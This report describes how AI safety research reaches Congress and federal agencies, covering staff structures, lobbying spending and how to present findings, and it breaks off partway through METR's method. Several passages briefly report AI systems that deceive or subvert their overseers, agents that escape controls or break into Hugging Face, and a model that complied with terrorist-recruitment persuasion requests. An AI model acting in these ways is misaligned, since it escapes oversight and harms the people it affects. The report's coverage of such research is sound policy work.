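# How technical AI safety research reaches Washington policymakers, and how to improve it

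## Who produces the research and who in Washington uses it

Technical AI safety research is the part of computer science that studies how advanced AI systems fail, how people might misuse them, and how developers can keep them under control. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and much of it takes the form of evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. In the United States, people in Congress and a handful of federal agencies decide what to do about the results. Most of them are not technical specialists, so a finding usually passes through several people before anyone acts on it.

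Interest in Washington is strong but often unfocused. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the typical request from a congressional aide is "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. The legislation itself can be detailed. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft framework for governing frontier models that runs to nearly 270 pages.

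### The producers

Independent evaluators test models that others build. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that runs on donations, measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can finish on their own. Apollo Research, which began in London, looks for signs that a model deceives the people running it. It started on philanthropic grants and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Evaluators need the developer's permission to test a model before release, regardless of who funds them.

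Research non-profits spend more of their time on methods. Redwood Research works on getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers, and FAR.AI studies how safeguards fail. Philanthropy pays for most of this work, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has supported both groups. The non-profits overlap with the evaluators, since FAR.AI also tests commercial models.

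University groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. Like other academic groups, they rely on university salaries, government science grants and foundation gifts. Their members also come to Washington. FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) describes a conference held there in March, where Anka Reuel of Stanford explained why tests of AI agents often cannot support the policy decisions based on them. Stephen Casper of MIT argued at the same event that safety is a property of the whole ecosystem of models and users, so making one model safe achieves little if an unfiltered rival appears four months later.

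AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have their own safety teams, which see models earlier and in more detail than any outsider. The companies that pay for this work also lobby. According to Transformer's count of regulatory disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta spent $26 million. These totals include lobbying on subjects other than AI.

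Think tanks and campaign groups do a different job, though they often pass on the findings. A think tank such as RAND or the Center for a New American Security mainly analyses policy options. A campaign group such as Encode or Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a particular law or decision. Industry also has its own advocates. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, called on the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Some organisations fit more than one category. Patricia Paskov at RAND, for example, builds her own tests of how AI agents influence each other. It helps a policy office to know whether a visiting group ran the experiment or is passing on someone else's, and whether it is also seeking a vote.

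### Personal offices

A member of Congress's own staff is called the personal office. House offices are small, with a limit of 18 permanent and four additional employees, according to the House Chief Administrative Officer (2021), who estimated that an average of seven work in the district, mostly on constituents' problems. Senators from large states can have staffs up to five times as large as a House member's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2012).

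Job advertisements give the best systematic picture of what each congressional staff member does. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) drew on 1,377 advertisements that members of Congress placed between about December 2014 and February 2025. The table's first four ranks come from those advertisements. The last comes from the Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress*, a Harvard study that gathered views from over 140 people in and around Congress.

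| Rank | Main work | Issues covered |
|---|---|---|
| Chief of staff | Advises the member on strategy and policy, runs the office | All |
| Legislative director | Leads the legislative team, briefs the member on policy | All, plus a personal portfolio of 1–7 in the House |
| Legislative assistant | Drafts bills and amendments, writes memos, meets outside groups | 1–9 |
| Legislative correspondent | Answers constituents' mail, researches replies, tracks bills | 1–8 in some Senate offices |
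| Fellow | Brings outside expertise for some months to over a year | Varies |

Legislative assistants matter most to a researcher because their job includes meeting outside groups and turning what they bring into memos and bill text. An assistant may cover technology as one of nine subjects. Job advertisements for the position typically ask for no more than two years of relevant congressional experience. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes 50 to 70 meetings that the pseudonymous Orpheus had with staffers in May and June 2023, while working at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. Most were with legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, and a few were with legislative directors.

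The ranks are only a guide, because each member runs the office as he or she likes. The Congressional Research Service counted as many as 500 separate employing entities in the House and about 135 in the Senate, each setting its own job criteria. If the member or legislative director trusts a fellow, or even an intern, as the office's expert on AI, that junior person can have more influence on the subject than anyone else there.

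### Committees

Most bills take shape in committees, whose staff are usually more specialised and stay longer than those in personal offices. People the Belfer Center consulted said that personal offices use committee staff in three ways. They ask them whether a piece of technical information is sound and what its politics are. They borrow the committee's contacts among academics and companies. They also ask what a bill contains and where it is heading, since committee staff do much of the drafting and can change the text. A finding that persuades a committee aide can therefore reach many offices through someone they already consult.

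The difficulty is knowing which committee. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, told FAR.AI's March conference that AI policy runs through seven House committees and that the country still has no standing committee on information technology. The published account does not list his seven, but the House's division of labour makes the number easy to believe:

- Science, Space, and Technology oversees the federal standards institute that tests AI models.
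- Energy and Commerce covers consumer protection and telecommunications.
- Judiciary covers copyright and criminal law.
- Armed Services covers military use.
- Foreign Affairs covers export controls, and approved the Chip Security Act, a bill on verifying where advanced chips end up.
- Homeland Security covers civilian cyber defence.
- Financial Services covers banks, where Foster expects AI agents to compress a run on deposits from days to minutes.

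The Senate divides the work differently. Its Commerce Committee handles both the standards institute and much of consumer protection, while its Banking Committee handles export controls. A researcher with a result about chips would therefore visit Foreign Affairs staff in the House and Banking staff in the Senate. Chairs come from the majority party and choose most of their committee's staff, so both can change when the majority does. Dille reported in November 2026 that Democrats would take over the majority in January.

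### The support agencies, and the one that closed

Congress also has its own research bodies. The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, answers members' questions confidentially and writes background reports. Staffers value its fast overviews and its knowledge of what earlier Congresses tried, but they told the Belfer Center that the service's generalists often treat technical subjects superficially. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes and assesses technologies. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what a bill would cost, which can determine whether it passes, but does not assess the technology behind it.

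From 1972 to 1995, Congress had an office for that purpose, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created it because members felt they depended too heavily on the executive branch's experts; Representative Chuck Mosher complained during the House debate that they were "constantly outmanned and outgunned". The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes how it worked. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board with a non-voting director. Only a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start a study. The office laid out the likely effects of a technology without recommending a specific policy. For much of its existence, the law capped its staff at 143, and the office relied heavily on outside contractors.

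The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. Admirers found them balanced and authoritative, while critics said the studies cost too much, arrived too late for the legislative calendar and sometimes showed bias. The critics' most influential argument in 1995 was that other agencies could do the same work. A new Republican majority under Newt Gingrich was cutting government, and it ended the office's funding. The office then cost about $22 million a year ($21.3 million after a late cut), or about $45 million in today's dollars by Transformer's estimate. Congress never repealed the founding statute, so the office still exists in law. Proposals to revive or replace it recur, including the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill for a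 congressional science and technology adviser.

The nearest successor is a GAO team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. GAO had been writing occasional technology assessments since 2002 and set up the dedicated team in January 2019 with 49 people. Transformer puts it at more than 100 now, while GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for that year. GAO has been shrinking since that projection, so the team may not have reached that size. The agency's budget request for fiscal 2027 would pay for 3,210 staff in total, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. FedScoop reported that more than 120 employees took a first round of buyouts, and that the information technology group, which is separate from this team, was hit particularly hard.

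The GAO team works closer to the pace of Congress than OTA did. It will review draft legislation or help prepare a hearing in as little as 24 hours, and it produces two-page explainers in three months. Between 2019 and early 2025 it also published 32 full technology assessments, including two on generative AI in 2024. GAO believes it has substantially closed the gaps in scientific support that an outside review found in 2019. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. They can both be right, because GAO was measuring itself against a list of services, while Kosar was comparing the team with OTA, which worked only on technology and had the backing of a board of legislators from both parties.

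### The executive branch

Five bodies matter most for frontier AI:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the government.
- The National Security Agency's Super Intelligence Security Center works on the security of AI systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure.
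- The Department of Energy funds large-scale science, and in August 2026 its Office of Science agreed to work with NIST on AI.
- The White House has a new Super Intelligence Force, and the president has asked his science advisory council for a report on AI's risks.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes a recent executive order that directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI, which began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, is therefore now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Anyone searching for its work needs all three names.

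CAISI is the natural reader for a technical finding because its staff run similar tests, but it is small and unsettled. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months in the job. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two anonymous former officials told the news agency that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could soften the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

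CAISI no longer makes its test results public, where Congress could read them, but it still publishes guidance for developers. On 16 October 2026, CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents escape their controls during training or testing. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government guidance of its kind.

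### From paper to member

A result from FAR.AI shows the usual route from research to Washington. Kellin Pelrine and his team asked several frontier models to persuade a simulated user to join ISIS, and made similar requests about drug trafficking and child sexual abuse. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied about 90% of the time on the extreme prompts, without any trick to get around its safeguards. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4 and Google's later Gemini 3.1 Pro had compliance rates near zero.

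The intermediary was the March conference, which FAR.AI ran with RAND, the Center for a New American Security and the Foundation for American Innovation. Pelrine presented the work there to an audience drawn from more than 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists. FAR.AI's account does not name an office that used the finding, so the remaining steps are the usual ones, not a record of what happened in this case.

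A legislative assistant hears the talk or, more likely, receives a summary afterwards. The summary competes with a lot of other material, since one former staffer estimated for the Belfer Center that about 90% of what reaches an office is unrequested. If the subject fits the member's interests, the assistant asks someone on a committee whether the test is sound. The assistant first has to work out which committee to ask, because terrorist recruitment falls under Homeland Security, crimes against children under Judiciary, and the testing of models under Science. The assistant then writes a memo of about a page, and the legislative director decides whether it is worth the member's time. The member might question a witness, write to Google, or sponsor an amendment.

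Much of a study's content can be lost before it reaches policymakers. "An AI model will recruit terrorists" fits in a memo more easily than the comparison between five models, but the comparison is the part relevant to policy. It suggests that companies already know how to fix the problem and do not do so consistently, which is an argument for testing before release. The researcher will seldom be present to explain this. Orpheus's 50 to 70 meetings in 2023 led to introductions to two members of Congress.

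## Where the channels are thin

People who work between AI research and Congress mostly agree that the connection is weak, but they disagree about why. Some of the evidence comes from measurement, including interviews and surveys of congressional staff, budget records of how many people Congress employs, and companies' disclosures of their lobbying spending. But claims about the main cause, such as too little expertise or too little political will, rest largely on the experience of people with a stake in the answer.

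### Where staff look for science

The closest look at what staff want comes from a fisheries biologist who became a Senate aide. Sheril Kirshenbaum (2024), in *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making*, interviewed 26 current and former senior staffers between March and September 2022. Fifteen had most recently worked for Democrats and eleven for Republicans, and all had drafted science legislation. She asked where they would look for information on three subjects: PFAS (a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals), genetically modified organisms and climate change. Their answers barely changed from one subject to the next. She then ranked ten sources by how often staffers mentioned them and how favourably they spoke of them:

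1. Party leadership
2. Committee staff
3. The internet
4. Constituents
5. Colleagues in other offices
6. Government resources such as the Congressional Research Service
7. Industry lobbyists
8. Academic scientists
9. Think tanks
10. Non-governmental organisations

Kirshenbaum later described the research for a wider audience in *"R&D" Means Something Different on Capitol Hill*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. She gives the number of interviews as 30 and reports that nobody would call a scientist first. She also groups lobbyists with party leaders and committee staff as sources that come ahead of universities, think tanks and non-profits. Lobbyists did rank above academic scientists, but only by one place, coming seventh and well below an internet search. The longest-serving staff relied on lobbyists more than that ranking suggests, while staff with less than three years in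 the job were the most likely to use the internet and the support agencies.

In the interviews, one Republican aide described asking lobbyists how a measure would affect science committee members' constituents and whether it fitted the president's budget request. The aide wanted quick, plain answers. Research papers rarely cover either question. A lobbyist can also tell an aide what compromise a company would accept, which an independent researcher usually cannot.

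Some staff complained that scientists expected data to settle questions that also involved money, constituents and party strategy. Others said that groups of scientists arrived separately with different messages on the same subject. One Democratic aide said that visitors bring a crisis every day, and that 95% of the time they are not telling the truth. The percentage is rhetorical, but an AI safety researcher with a warning can expect similar distrust.

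According to Kirshenbaum, staff in both parties complained that scientists mainly visit Democrats. She saw the same pattern in the Senate, where visiting scientists rarely mentioned meeting with Republican offices, even those representing their home states. Her dissertation has weaker evidence of what Republican staff think of scientists. Its quotes about scientists neglecting Republicans and about Republicans automatically distrusting universities both come from Democratic aides. The Republicans she quotes make narrower objections, to overreliance on statistical models and to how people use and present research.

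Kirshenbaum's study has other limits. She found participants through her own contacts and their acquaintances. She also did the interviews and most of the analysis herself, but a second reader checked 30% of the transcripts and largely agreed with her coding. Most importantly, the study covers science in general. She did not ask about AI, and she finished her interviews more than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

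It is also unclear where an AI safety organisation would fall in Kirshenbaum's ranking. METR, for example, is a non-profit that does scientific work, so an aide might treat it like a university laboratory or might suspect it of chasing donations, as one Republican aide said of non-profits. A relationship can evidently matter more than the type of organisation, since some of her interviewees frequently called think tanks they trusted even though think tanks came ninth overall.

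### What Congress can absorb

In a 2016 survey of senior congressional staffers, 81% called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. The survey is cited by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. This is the clearest measured gap between what staff value and what they get, but the survey is ten years old and covers all kinds of policy, and some of the other 76% may have been fairly content.

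In 2019, the Belfer Center similarly described a divide between the information Congress receives and the information it can absorb. Staffing records support part of that diagnosis. Between 1979 and 2015, congressional committee staff fell from 3,575 to about 2,213, and staff at the support agencies fell from 6,499 to 3,833. According to the Brennan Center, the House Science Committee lost nearly 45% of its staff between 1994 and 2016.

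Figures on technical knowledge are less complete. The Brennan Center reports that only 2% of congressional staff have doctorates. One agency leader estimated for the Belfer Center that about 5% of members had someone with a science or technology background in their personal office. Neither figure is specific to AI. A doctorate in chemistry does not make someone an expert on AI evaluations, and many good AI engineers have no doctorate.

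The evidence that outside research serves policymakers poorly comes from personal accounts. People told the Belfer Center that outside material was often too dense, lacked clear policy implications or came from someone with an interest in the result. They regarded academics as more objective than most outside sources but found their work slow to digest. Kirshenbaum's interviewees sounded more suspicious of universities, perhaps because the Belfer Center's contributors included scientists and academics as well as congressional staff.

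Trust does not always determine whom staff call first. The Brennan Center cites research in which staffers of both parties trusted the congressional support agencies, and even the most ideological trusted them twice as much as outside sources that shared their ideology. Yet Kirshenbaum ranked government resources sixth, with newer staff using them most. A researcher without contacts in Congress may therefore be able to reach less experienced aides through an analyst at one of these agencies.

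### How many people make the case

The best-known count of people working in US AI governance comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. In 2025 he estimated that the field had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. AI governance here means work on laws, standards and institutions, not technical research on the models.

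Green-Lowe classified staff using organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He counted people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to the work their organisation did. He considered the result approximate but was confident that the true ratio of researchers to advocates was between three and four. He did not publish the list of people, so outsiders cannot easily check his count.

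The exclusions matter. Green-Lowe left out:

- technical alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended
- government employees
- professors without a link to a policy institute or advocacy group
- people who organise conferences, raise funds or recruit for the field
- people who oppose any active governance of AI
- most staff at British institutes, even when their work was relevant to US policy
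- the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI capabilities
- the ten staff of his own organisation, which was running out of money

The ratio of researchers to advocates depends on how Green-Lowe classified staff. It would have fallen to about 3.1 if he had counted his own ten staff as advocates, or risen to about 4.0 if he had instead counted Epoch AI's staff as researchers. Classifying people by job title also misses some advocacy, since a think tank fellow who spends a day each week briefing congressional staff still counts entirely as a researcher. Green-Lowe tried to correct for this by assuming that researchers spent 10% of their time on advocacy at half the effectiveness of a full-time advocate, which brought the ratio down to just under three.

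Green-Lowe's count supports the claim that the field employed more policy researchers than advocates in 2025, but not that it employed too many researchers. He compares research to surveying on a building site, where one surveyor can help a thousand carpenters but five surveyors are wasted on one carpenter. The comparison works if the purpose of research is to equip advocates. But AI companies and government testers also use research directly, and a technical result can be valuable before anyone has proposed a law based on it.

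The ratio also omits technical researchers, whom Green-Lowe excluded, so it does not show how many people at METR, Redwood Research or FAR.AI regularly speak to policymakers. It does not show how many think tank staff can explain technical results accurately, either. Having few advocates could matter less if several of them worked closely with technical teams, and more if most only repeated summaries.

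### Who can afford to keep turning up

Companies have far more money for regular contact with Congress. The table shows their lobbying totals for 2025 and what they had reported for 2026 by late October. The 2026 figures cover different periods, so they cannot be used to rank the companies.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26 million | $5.9 million, July to September |
| Google | $16.5 million | About $6.5 million, January to June |
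| Nvidia | $6 million | $6.0 million, January to September |
| OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $6 million | $9.4 million, January to September |

Transformer compiled the 2025 totals except Nvidia's. Nvidia's figures, and the third-quarter figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta's figures come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The half-year figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays Financial Times reporting.

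Lobbying spending by OpenAI and Anthropic has grown fastest, though from a small base. In nine months the two companies spent over 50% more than in all of 2025. Their combined spending reached a record $3.17 million in the second quarter, when Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Nvidia moved back ahead in the third quarter, spending $2.15 million to Anthropic's $2.11 million.

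These numbers are imprecise. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put third-quarter spending by Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at about $7.5 million, while the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax law definition of lobbying and the other two use the one in lobbying law. That makes the companies hard to compare, but it does not obviously explain why POGO's total is higher. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links the increase to criticism of the industry from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

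Safety groups' spending is harder to total because disclosure rules do not sort organisations by cause, and much of what these groups do, such as explaining research to staff, does not legally count as lobbying. If each of the 56 or so advocates Green-Lowe counted cost $200,000 a year in pay and overheads, an illustrative figure, the field would spend roughly $11 million, less than half of Meta's lobbying bill for 2025. That total would also include press work and public campaigns, so the part comparable with company lobbying would be smaller.

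The imbalance in lobbying money does not show which way every company is pushing. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company that lists a subject in its filings may support or oppose a particular provision. Anthropic listed export controls and child safety among its subjects, and OpenAI listed frameworks for safety oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability, but the filings do not establish that. Spending also does not prove that a company got what it wanted.

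Money clearly buys staff who can keep returning to the same offices. Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026) reports that lobbyists planned that March to turn more of their attention from the White House to Congress, after the administration published its AI framework. Years earlier, a former congressional aide warned the Belfer Center that offices without time to hear every side can rely too heavily on organisations that can stay in constant contact. A researcher who visits Washington twice a year is therefore at a disadvantage, even if every lobbyist is honest.

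### The shortage on the right

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which trains conservative staff on AI policy, told Transformer that there is "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right". That work puts him in a good position to notice the shortage, but it also gives him a reason to stress it.

Staffers told the Belfer Center that an office may accept an expert whose politics differ from its own as a temporary fellow on one subject, but hesitate to hire that person permanently. Some said this was a bigger problem for Republican members than for Democrats. If most available technologists lean left, Republican offices have fewer people they would consider hiring. Kirshenbaum's essay describes how outreach can make this worse. Scientists visit the offices they expect to be friendly, the neglected offices resent it, and each party ends up with its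 own pool of experts.

None of this is a count of technical staff by party, which would be the simplest check. There are also exceptions, such as Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the June draft framework for frontier models, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. The shortage will still matter after Democrats take the House majority in January, because Republicans hold the White House and most durable legislation needs votes from both parties.

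### What is the main bottleneck?

The disagreement over what to fix first matters because the same budget could pay for technical staff in government, advocates in Washington or research designed around a pending decision.

**Expertise in government.** The case for more in-house expertise rests on expensive mistakes, such as the "virtual fence" of sensors and cameras that Boeing built along the border. Congress spent nearly $1 billion on it between 2005 and 2011, and it never worked properly. The Brennan Center notes that signs of trouble had appeared by 2007, yet Congress evidently relied on Boeing's assurance that the technology was proven. Policymakers run the same risk with AI when the best-informed people in a meeting work for the company under discussion.

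Expert advice can also prevent a bad decision. In the early 1980s Congress was considering spending $86 billion on synthetic fuel made from coal. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in a 1982 report that the fuel was a less certain way to reduce oil imports than other options. Congress then cut over $60 billion from the plan. The Belfer Center credits the report for the cut, but falling oil prices probably contributed too. The Brennan Center also cites a study in which bills that used research language were 82% more likely than others to become law. This correlation doesn't show that the research helped the bills pass, because sponsors who cite research may also have better staff or less controversial bills.

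The strongest reply is that Congress could buy expertise if it wanted to. Kevin Kosar, who favours more of it, told Transformer that Congress can set the size and budget of its support agencies. Its failure to expand them may be a sign of weak political interest. Understanding an issue also does not guarantee that staff will judge it independently. A Democratic aide told Kirshenbaum that staff looked for experts to support the party's position, even when some of the party's claims were a stretch.

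**Advocacy.** Green-Lowe thinks Congress often lacks basic information that could be supplied without new research. In December 2024 he met people from at least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later he met a representative who did not know that people cannot readily see how a large language model reaches its answers. A competent advocate could explain either point in a short conversation. Full-time advocates can also practise their explanations, learn which ones work and return when a bill starts to advance. One Democratic aide told Kirshenbaum that scientists and other non-industry groups should invest more in lobbying.

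Still, Green-Lowe's examples do not show whether the surprised aides were persuaded or what their offices did next. More visits could also add to the problem that staff already describe. Non-governmental organisations came last in Kirshenbaum's ranking, partly because aides suspected them of serving their boards and donors. Ten new groups with ten different requests may make it harder for an office to know whom to believe. Advocacy can also tie an issue to one party, making it harder to get meetings with the other.

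**Political will.** Some campaigners argue that several useful measures are already well understood, but too few politicians care enough to adopt them. Their best example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can spot anyone trying to buy the makings of a dangerous pathogen. The Trump administration endorsed screening in its 2025 AI Action Plan, but by mid-2026 there was still no general legal requirement. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed mandatory tests of frontier models before release, but their bill has not become law. A Republican aide told Kirshenbaum that "politics drove decision making more than actual evidence."

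Political interest can also change faster than the research. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with the Paris AI Action Summit of early 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. She argues that giving decision-makers better information is a reasonable but limited way to raise their interest. Campaigners can also accept the current level of interest and look for measures that serve other goals, such as national security or preparation for cyberattacks, or draft proposals now and wait for an incident to bring attention back.

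Political will is a weak explanation because it can fit almost any failure if we judge will by whether a bill passed. Political will also depends partly on what staff know and whom they meet, so it is not fully separate from expertise or advocacy. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and in September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The fact that the accord is voluntary could be evidence of weak will, but it could also reflect poor preparation, since a well-drafted bill ready in July might have produced something stronger.

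An excellent study may still miss the question a policymaker's office has to decide. The Belfer Center often heard this complaint, and its contributors preferred material that was short, timely and written for its audience. Green-Lowe is more critical. He describes much AI governance research as several steps removed from a law, because someone must turn a general finding into a proposal, someone else must draft it, and an advocate must then persuade a politician. He cites a 73-page RAND report on whether AI could cause human extinction, in which the most frequent recommendation was more research.

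Researchers can reasonably reply that they cannot always know in advance which policy question will matter, and that if they study only pending bills they will miss problems politicians have not yet noticed. Tests for deceptive behaviour in AI models had to exist before anyone could propose requiring them. Better-targeted papers would also have done little for the offices that lacked basic facts. Some research that seems irrelevant may only be badly presented, and presentation is much easier to fix than a research agenda.

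Each of these explanations may hold for different decisions. When party leaders have already taken a position, Kirshenbaum's interviews suggest that another expert or a clearer paper will have limited effect on the vote. On a technical detail that leaders have not noticed, such as what a required evaluation must measure, one well-informed aide could make a large difference. The Brennan Center reasoned similarly in 2023 when it proposed that a new expert hub for Congress start with issues such as AI regulation, before partisan lines had formed. That argument weakens as the parties take positions.

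Better evidence could separate the explanations. Each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too little expertise | Offices that gain a technical aide catch more errors and improve more bill text than similar offices without one |
| Too little advocacy | Offices that receive visits act more often than offices that receive the same material by email |
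| Too little political will | A stalled proposal advances after an incident, without new research, staff or campaigning |
| Research that misses policy questions | Offices make more use of research designed around a pending decision than of equally clear research that was not |

A research group could test the effects of visits and better-targeted research in one experiment. It could randomly choose which of the 535 voting members' offices in Congress receive a visit, and separately choose which receive research built around a pending decision. It could then compare the questions, letters and amendments that followed. Researchers have experimented on congressional offices before. Kirshenbaum cites a 2016 randomised field experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman on whether campaign contributions help people gain access to congressional officials. The design would be imperfect, because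 staff in different offices talk to each other and one committee aide can influence many members.

Researchers can't randomly assign political will, so the closest substitute for an experiment is to follow a fixed set of proposals before and after a major incident and record how much advocates and lobbyists do in each period. The record has to begin before the incident. Otherwise, a sudden rise in political interest will be hard to distinguish from the rise in lobbying that comes with it.

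## Turning a technical finding into evidence a policy office can use

Researchers write papers for other researchers, who want to know whether the method is sound and what it adds to earlier work. A congressional aide reading the same paper has to decide whether the member should do something about it. Getting from one to the other takes five steps:

1. Decide which policy question the finding bears on.
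2. State the claim in one sentence.
3. Say how sure the authors are, and why.
4. Say what the finding does not show.
5. Attach an option the office could act on.

The steps are an untested checklist that responds to complaints staff made to the Belfer Center and to Kirshenbaum. FAR.AI's persuasion test, in which Gemini 3 Pro complied with requests to recruit a simulated user to ISIS, illustrates each step.

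The result is most relevant to whether companies should have to test models before release. The claim might then name the model and keep the comparison: "Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with about 90% of extreme persuasion requests, while four other leading models complied with almost none."

Words such as "likely" are a poor way to express confidence, because readers attach different odds to them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, ties such words to fixed ranges of probability, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) recommends that AI researchers learn from this practice. A small research group can give the probability itself and then the reason for it. For the persuasion test, the reason would include how many prompts the team tried and how much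 the results varied between runs, neither of which appears in FAR.AI's published summary of the talk.

A brief should state a finding's limits as specifically as the finding itself. Pelrine's team used a simulated user, so the result does not show how many real people the model would persuade. It also applies only to the versions the team tested. Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford told the same conference that users cannot reliably tell which version of a model they are getting, because companies can update a model without notice or switch to a compressed variant at busy times. The brief should therefore give the version tested and the date of the test.

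The option could be a letter asking Google what it changed between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or a request that CAISI add persuasion to its tests. Some scientists will be uncomfortable recommending an action. The IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and the Office of Technology Assessment followed a similar rule. A researcher who shares that view can instead offer two or three options with the drawbacks of each, which still gives the aide something to put in a memo.

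### Validity and reliability

Confidence and limits are harder to explain when the finding is a test score. In a talk at the conference, Anka Reuel said that evaluations policymakers rely on must be valid and reliable. An evaluation is valid if it measures what the claim requires, and reliable if its score reflects the system's real performance and not noise.

Her example of poor validity is HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI used to support its claim that GPT-5 can help people make healthcare decisions. According to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, OpenAI had not matched the test items to clinically recognised conditions or shown that scores predict what happens to patients. An office could have a very precise score from such a test and still not know whether people who followed the model's advice did well.

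To illustrate reliability, Reuel used the example of an AI agent that screens people for benefits and has a reported accuracy of 90%. Once she allowed for uncertainty, its actual accuracy could have been anywhere from 72% to 100%. The published summary does not include her calculation, but a small test alone could produce a range that wide. Under the simplest textbook formula, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points on ten cases, about six on 100, and about two on 1,000. If a purchasing rule required 85% accuracy, Reuel's range would not be enough to determine whether the agent met it.

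She also pointed out that the same 90% can cover very different kinds of failure. Suppose the agent screens 100 people, half of them eligible, and makes ten mistakes. If it turns away ten eligible people, it has rejected one in five of those who qualify. If it instead lets through ten ineligible people, no eligible person is turned away, and a later check could catch the errors. A member of Congress would care a great deal about that difference, which the accuracy score doesn't show.

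An aide with no technical training can apply both requirements by asking what a score is supposed to predict and how much it would change if someone ran the test again.

### A time horizon of 11, 71 or more than 270 hours

METR's measurements of AI progress have reached far more people than most safety research. In The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford calls them "hugely influential" well beyond Silicon Valley. But readers often misunderstand them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how people took METR's first study, from March 2025, as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years.

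METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. For a task that takes a person *t* hours, the curve has this form:

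P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

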